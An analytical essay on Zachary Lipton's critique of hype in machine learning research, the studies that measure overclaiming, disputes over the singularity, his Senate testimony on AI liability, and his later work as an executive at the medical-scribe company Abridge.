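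These totals cover every field on the site, but AI has grown faster than most. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap because it limits how much science gets recorded to what volunteer moderators have time for, wrote that submissions in the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. The volume supports Lipton and Steinhardt's point about overstretched reviewers, though the site's moderators don't do the work of conference reviewers. It doesn't show that the average paper exaggerates more. In 2018 they blamed the growth in submissions on the popularity of deep learning, and now software also helps each author write more.

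Researchers have begun to measure whether exaggeration has increased. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted sensational words, such as those that stress a paper's novelty or importance, in NeurIPS abstracts. The rate rose by about half, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in arXiv papers from outside machine learning. The gap widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available, so these tools may account for some of the rise. Earlier research on about 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical work funded by the US National Institutes of Health also found significant growth in hype between 1985 and 2020, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025).

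Counting words doesn't distinguish a boast from an accurate description of a large advance. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to compare claims with evidence. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, a third big conference. They used eight AI models to search the rest of each paper for support and score each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Scores rose by 0.028 on average when the models were also given the reviewers' comments. Two human evaluators also rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was decent, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the sample was small. James and colleagues included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so their collection is better suited to training a detector than to surveying the field.

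None of this research covers all four habits. Checking for sensational wording is close to checking for misuse of language, and comparing claims with evidence would catch some guesses presented as explanations, but neither method would detect a pointless theorem.

### Remedies and objections

Lipton and Steinhardt's basic remedy was for authors to stop overclaiming. They advised authors to ask what worked and why, and to use ablation studies, error analysis and checks on whether a result holds in different settings. Before including an explanation, authors should ask whether they would rely on it to get a system working. Reviewers should ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They should favor a paper that reports one simple idea that worked and two that failed over a paper that combines all three and reports only the total gain. Lipton and Steinhardt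 also wanted more surveys that strip out exaggerated claims and more room for critical essays at conferences, though they admitted a conflict of interest in asking for the latter.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship," which Lipton wrote with Jacob Steinhardt, includes several objections to its own argument. Readers of earlier drafts had suggested that research might progress faster if it were quicker and less careful, just as some noisy training methods reach a good answer sooner than more exact ones. The 2012 paper that began the boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablation studies to test what each contributed, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting might have done the field more harm than good. Strict standards could also keep out unusual, original ideas and slow publication,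 as in economics, where a single paper can take years to publish. Another objection was that perhaps some researchers should invent things while others refine their work.

Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that these objections had merit. They replied that meeting their standards often takes only a few extra days, and that an author who can't share an idea without breaking the rules should break them. The reply is convincing for careful wording, since a modest sentence takes no longer to write than a boastful one. Whether it holds for ablation studies depends on how long the experiment takes. Retraining a very large model with each part removed in turn would take far longer than a few days, and they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that computing limits can make ablation impractical.

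Specialists also disagree about which words count as misused. In April 2026 Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, complained in *In ML, everyone’s Humpty Dumpty* that machine learning researchers now call a model "causal" if it merely predicts each item from the ones before it. A commenter answered that econometricians had used the word in a similar way for decades. Another gave an example of how a confusing term from statistics can cause errors in research. The commenter recalled rejecting a paper by an eminent cosmologist and a younger colleague who had used "non-parametric" statistics, took the name to mean that their method had no adjustable quantities, and so misjudged how well it fit the data.

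### From paper to headline

Lipton and Steinhardt's clearest example of a research claim reaching the press without its qualification concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported that their program surpassed "human-level performance" on ImageNet classification, but they carefully limited the claim to that task. Less careful papers followed. An article in Quartz later described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities", with no such limit, although researchers had shown that these networks could mistake Asian people dressed in red for ping-pong balls. Lipton and Steinhardt also cited newspapers that called one program a "simulated brain" and credited another with "mimicking human levels of understanding". Those stories show that the press likes human comparisons, but not where reporters got them.

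Careful authors often contribute to hype through their titles. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses the paper that popularized "chain of thought" as a name for text that a language model writes before its answer. That paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues call this glosslighting, in which a speaker uses a word with a narrow technical meaning, lets the audience hear the richer human one, and can retreat to the technical meaning if anyone objects. They find the same double meaning in "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination", which for a language model means false or invented output. Their press examples of "hallucination" include the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans".

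They add the retreat to Lipton and Steinhardt's account of suggestive definitions, and it explains why such words survive criticism. But they also say that glosslighting requires no intent to deceive, only foreseeable effects and incentives that reward ambiguity, so almost any technical term that catches on could qualify. They concede that "agent" has a long and legitimate history in computer science. They describe an AI agent plainly as a loop that generates text and calls other software, which is accurate enough but doesn't show how much the system can do.

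Overclaiming in AI is as old as the field's name. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to attract money for a summer workshop. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) recalls that a year later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing", a name that would probably have attracted less press.

Thais also puts researchers near the start of the process, and describes a cycle in which laboratories, funders and the media raise one another's expectations. One example is a paper in which DeepMind researchers called their Go program "superhuman". This is weaker than the dermatology case, because Go has a clear test of skill and a program that reliably beats the best players passes it. The example of Baidu, a Chinese technology company caught cheating on ImageNet to help its marketing, is more damning, though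 it involves dishonesty rather than loose language.

The support for the rest of the cycle is mostly argument. LaCroix and colleagues reason that headlines feed back into research and company messaging, but they don't measure this effect. Lipton had met investors who were drawn to startups by press coverage of their research, but that is one person's firsthand evidence. He and Steinhardt noticed that investors had become keen on chatbots at about the time papers and the press began describing them in human terms, but said they couldn't tell which had caused which. The Facebook chatbots are a further complication because the loose wording came from the company's blog, not the paper.

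Lipton and Steinhardt thought human-sounding language in research papers was probably partly to blame when, in 2017, the European Parliament considered rules that would apply if robots "become or are made self-aware". They gave no evidence that anyone who drafted the text had read such papers, and legislators could just as easily have got the idea of a self-aware robot from films.

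## What Lipton thinks the public should worry about

Lipton's main charge against AI misinformation is that it makes people worry about the wrong things. After he compared AI coverage to the press's failure to explain derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis, a reader asked what the harm was and how the comparison worked. Lipton answered that people were focusing on problems such as sentient AI and were "oblivious" to more concrete ones:

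- discrimination by algorithms that make decisions about people;
- jobs lost to automation;
- "mindless" recommender systems, which choose what people see online and optimize only for clicks. His example was fake news on Facebook.

The comparison with derivatives fits the neglect Lipton described, because derivatives were dangerous before the crash and newspapers barely explained them. But it doesn't show that talk of sentient machines pushes other problems aside, since newspapers hadn't been distracted by scare stories about imaginary financial products. Lipton's best evidence that it does was his 2018 complaint that policymakers were earnestly meeting to discuss the rights of robots when they should have been discussing discrimination. Those meetings may have wasted time, but the same people might not have discussed discrimination without them.

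Other readers of the essay described harms other than distraction. A consultant wrote that customers increasingly expected too much of AI because of popular science coverage. Several readers worried that frightened voters or politicians would block useful research, and one compared this to the public's resistance to genetically modified crops.

Lipton described another harm in a September 2018 talk at EmTech, a technology conference. According to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018), he said it was getting harder to tell a real advance from "snake oil", and criticized boosters for claiming that AI has human-like abilities. The danger was that people would trust algorithms too much in driving and medical diagnosis. Deep learning systems often struggle when real-world conditions change, so a doctor who believes a program is as good as a specialist may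 not notice when it starts to fail. Lipton also warned that policymakers "don't read the scientific literature" but do read clickbait.

Misplaced trust in machines and fear of killer robots can both come from overestimating what a machine can do. This shared cause supports Lipton's case better than his remark about distraction does. A reader who learns the limits of a diagnostic program is less likely to make either mistake.

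### The dispute over the singularity

In the 2017 essay, Lipton called the singularity "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science" and said the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularized it. The remark started one of the longest arguments in the comments.

One reader defended Kurzweil by arguing that technological capability grows along a double exponential curve:

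W = W₀ × exp(C₁ × exp(C₂ × t))

Here W is a measure such as calculations per second per dollar, t is time, and the other terms are constants. On this curve, even the percentage rate of growth keeps rising. A reply, apparently from Lipton, objected that technology "is not a quantity", so it can't be doubly exponential. The reader had a fair answer, since calculations per dollar are a quantity. Others pointed out that the reader's linked data stopped in 1998 and that the speed of single processors had since stalled. The reader quoted Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional molecular computing would take over when ordinary chips reached their limit.

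Even someone who could forecast computing costs perfectly couldn't infer from them how intelligent machines would become. One critic claimed that an infinitely fast processor would scarcely help because researchers had no idea what to compute. That now looks wrong, since GPT-2 improved on earlier models largely through more computing power and data. The critic's request for a list of the problems that researchers were about to solve was more reasonable. Another reader objected that demanding facts about the future amounts to asking for clairvoyance.

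Another objection was that Lipton had merged distinct ideas. One reader, who disliked Kurzweil's version of the singularity but took seriously the version put forward by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that critics "smear them all together" and then laugh at the silliest. Kurzweil extrapolates from long-run trends in technology. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a machine that can improve its own design, so that each improvement helps it make the next. This may never happen, but it depends on how much AI research a machine can do, which researchers can investigate. Lipton was therefore right that "singularity" has no reliable definition, but too sweeping in denying that it has any connection to science.

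The commenter who thought journalists already separated narrow from general AI also called general AI an existential threat, and said neither Lipton nor anyone else had "the slightest clue" how far away it was. In his reply, Lipton disputed the quality of the journalism but did not address this claim. Another reader suggested that a working researcher would have at least a rough idea of when general AI would arrive, and that it would be later than the press implied. If the first commenter is right that nobody knows, then nobody can confidently dismiss concern about general AI as a distraction.

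Lipton also avoided the harder case when he chose "sentient AI" as the wrong problem. A machine without feelings would still be dangerous if it were very capable and pursued something people don't want.

By 2023 such fears were hard to attribute mainly to outsiders. In May more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis (Goudarzi, 2023). Hassabis had featured in the Vanity Fair article that Lipton criticized six years earlier. Their signatures show that leading people in the field took the risk seriously, though they may have misjudged it.

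Some critics responded much as Lipton had in 2017. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype" that distracted regulators from present harms such as exploited labor and biased algorithms. Self-interest is a more plausible motive for the heads of AI companies than for an emeritus professor, but the signers' motives don't determine whether they were right.

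### General AI in late 2026

AI has since become far more capable. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. For the best models, that length was about an hour in March 2025, and it has risen steeply since. Most of the tasks involve software.

Forecasts of general AI have been less steady. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that expected dates moved much closer in early 2025, then later that year moved further away than where they had started. The commenter's claim that nobody knows the date has therefore held up well.

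Lipton's claim that the singularity has no connection to science holds up less well today. METR tests abilities that matter for AI research, and a machine would need those abilities to improve itself.

None of this shows whether a lender's algorithm discriminates or a recommender system optimizes only for clicks, which are two of the neglected problems on Lipton's list. The third, jobs lost to automation, becomes more pressing as software completes longer tasks on its own. But METR measures tasks, and software can take over some of the tasks in a job without eliminating the job.

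Writers can also misinform the public by playing AI down. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) criticizes a skeptic for leaving readers "wildly less equipped" to understand current AI. Predicting the next piece of text is one stage of training a language model, but the article argues that models trained only that way are nothing like today's. Lipton's 2019 description of GPT-2 as a next-word predictor was accurate, but a reader who applied it to the models of 2026 would underestimate them.

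### Advice to the Senate

In November 2023 Lipton addressed policymakers in a written statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability. He wrote in a personal capacity but disclosed that he was chief scientific officer of Abridge, whose software turns recordings of medical visits into draft notes. In *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, Lipton (2023) compared turning general calls for safe and unbiased AI into law to legislating that people "be good", though he thought the calls had started a useful national discussion. He recommended separate rules for particular uses of AI, because each use has its own harms and the people affected have different ways to seek redress.

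Lipton wanted AI rules to target outcomes rather than technical details. A recent executive order had defined foundation models, general-purpose models trained on huge amounts of data, by their tens of billions of parameters. He objected that researchers might match those models within a year with a tenth as many parameters. He didn't discuss the drawback that some outcomes become visible only after people have been harmed, whereas a regulator can count parameters before a company releases a model.

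Lipton also opposed laws requiring "explainable AI" methods, which are supposed to show why a model made a decision. He wrote that these methods generally contradict one another and had failed most tests with human users. This argument builds on his 2016 paper about interpretability. He approved of red teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, but said it was more a "vibe" than a defined practice, so a law requiring it would be unclear.

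Lipton proposed judging liability by how much control a person keeps. He imagined a chatbot that diagnoses a patient and enters a treatment plan that others carry out without any doctor's review. In that case, he thought all the liability should fall on those who develop and deploy the chatbot. If a doctor only consults the chatbot and then decides, Lipton found its role hard to distinguish from that of a Google search, and Google is seldom held responsible for malpractice. He left open what the rules should be between these extremes.

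The principle is sensible, but the Google comparison doesn't fit draft notes well. A search result enters the patient's record only if a doctor puts it there, whereas a draft note becomes part of the record once a tired doctor signs it. The comparison also favors companies like Abridge, since their customers' doctors review the output.

On privacy, Lipton advised concentrating on what AI changes. A model trained on patients' data may memorize some of it and reveal it to someone else, especially after long training on a small dataset. Developers can test for this, or remove identifying details before training. Lipton said he worried most about more ordinary matters: cybersecurity, access controls, and following data retention rules. He warned against rethinking data policy in general just because new companies have lots of data. This too was convenient for Abridge, which had advertised a proprietary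 dataset derived from more than 1.5 million medical encounters. Software that records visits also creates a privacy problem, because it preserves conversations that doctors would once have only summarized.

Lipton didn't mention extinction or general AI. Another participant, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, looked further ahead, calling liability a critical tool for dealing with AI's risks both today and in the future in a summary of the testimony, *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023). The forum could evidently discuss both, which counts against the idea that long-term worries must displace immediate ones. Abridge reposted Lipton's statement on its website in March 2025, so by then his personal submission also served as company publicity.

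### From critic to executive

Lipton is now Abridge's chief technology officer, and the company calls him a co-founder, although his early role was as an adviser. He has said that Shiv Rao, the cardiologist who co-founded Abridge and is its chief executive, approached him around the time the company was founded in 2018. When Abridge hired Lipton as its first chief scientific officer in February 2023, it described him as a long-time adviser, and Rao said they had met five years earlier. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, wrote that by March 2025 Rao was the only founding member left on the executive team, which included Lipton.

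His ties to the company may go back to the years when he criticized hype most actively. By then he had also worked with Amazon and Microsoft. He has always had commercial connections while writing his criticism, though he has much more at stake now.

*Abridge wants to be the operating system for medicine* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Abridge had raised about $830 million and was worth $5.3 billion. More than 300 health systems used its software, and its backers included Nvidia's venture arm and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The software writes a note, billing codes and a summary for the patient. In June 2026 Abridge announced a broader product that also suggests topics and guidelines during a visit and prepares orders afterwards.

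Since 2023, Lipton has spoken publicly mostly about medicine. His recent statements on general AI, catastrophic risk or press hype are hard to find, so it is unclear whether he would still call the singularity quasi-religious.

### Checking notes written by a machine

He has spoken in much more detail about how to tell whether medical AI works. In SuperDataScience's *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024), he described Abridge's product as a chain of systems. One transcribes the speech, others work out who spoke and when, and a language model writes the summary. A change to the transcription alters what every later system receives, so improving one part can make another worse. Abridge therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each part.

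The final note is the hardest thing to score. A program that sorts images into categories is either right or wrong, but two differently worded notes can both be correct. In *How Abridge Uses AI to Help Doctors Spend More Time With Patients* (2025), an interview published by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, Lipton compared the problem to translation, where an answer can differ from the reference in the dataset without being wrong. He had told SuperDataScience that any automated score gives only "a partial view", so clinicians also have to judge the notes.

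According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Abridge first shows a new version's output to a group of medical professionals, then runs a larger trial with early users "trained to be especially vigilant" about quality. That should catch many errors, but the trial can't measure how often ordinary doctors would miss one, because its users are unusually vigilant.

Some of Lipton's examples are useful because they are specific. General speech recognition software turned the diabetes drug Ozempic into "Olympic" and COVID-19 into "COBRA-19". He said available systems were around 4% accurate on medical terms newer than their training data, a test an outsider could easily repeat. This low accuracy also helps explain why Abridge built its own speech recognition, so the example supports a sales argument as well as a technical one.

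Doctors can check a note for invented content by highlighting part of it and jumping to the matching passage in the transcript or audio. Lipton joked that nobody worries about microphones hallucinating. Highlighting helps less with omissions, because a doctor can't highlight a symptom that the software left out.

He also said, without giving data, that a draft gets doctors perhaps 90 or 95% of the way to a finished note, and that they find the supporting evidence 99% of the time. In *Troubling Trends*, he and Steinhardt had asked researchers to separate what they had shown from what they believed, and by that standard both figures are impressions. In *Interview with Shiv Rao, CEO of Abridge*, Rao told Polevikov and Koshykov (2026) that Abridge publishes benchmarks and tries to make its white papers "as unsalesy as possible", though he admitted it doesn't always succeed.

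Benchmarks chosen by the seller can't settle whether the product helps. To find out, researchers without a stake in the company would have to assign doctors at random to work with or without the software, then compare the time spent on paperwork and the errors and omissions in the signed notes. A trial that measured only doctors' satisfaction would not detect the danger Lipton described at EmTech, because a doctor who trusts the software too much may be very satisfied with it.

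### The "agentic" year

Lipton's recent predictions are bolder than his remarks on testing. In Bloomberg Intelligence's *Abridge Moving AI From Scribing to Clinical Workflows*, he called 2026 "the year of fundamental, agentic transformation of the workflow". Agentic AI carries out a series of steps, often by operating other software, instead of only producing text. In October 2025 he had already said on OpenAI's podcast that he wanted to support doctors "for the entirety of their visits" (Abridge, *OpenAI Podcast*, 2025). He had once mocked OpenAI's publicity. *Abridge CTO on Epic and what's after AI scribing* (Aguilar, 2026) lists coding and prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment, among the work Abridge wanted to streamline. Lipton also discussed the threat from Epic, a large medical records software company that competes with Abridge's main product.

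The slogan refers to a real product. Rao described a partnership with the insurer Highmark in which the software recognizes a doctor's spoken order for a sleep study, finds the patient's insurance rules and lists the questions that remain. If the doctor asks them, approval can come during the visit instead of weeks later. An outsider could check this by counting how many approvals come during the visit and how many are later reversed. "Fundamental transformation" is much harder to check because Lipton didn't say what would count as one, and in 2018 he would probably have objected to the phrase.

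Rao went further in May 2026, saying that "AI is underhyped", as are the valuations of companies with "real fundamentals". Lipton told SuperDataScience in 2024 that he did not aspire to take doctors out of the loop, and he distinguished the claims Abridge could responsibly make from more whimsical ideas about the future.

Lipton's commercial interest is a good reason to discount his unsupported claims about the product's benefits and about how fast medicine will change. It is a weaker reason to doubt what he says about the difficulty of testing, because he learned this from experience and it doesn't make the product easier to sell. His commercial interest is harder to separate from his views on liability. He proposed that developers take on more liability as doctors keep less control, which Abridge could easily accept when its software only drafted notes for doctors to correct. As the software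 moves into billing codes, clinical orders and advice during the visit, doctors may review less of what it does, and Lipton's rule would make the company liable for more of its mistakes.
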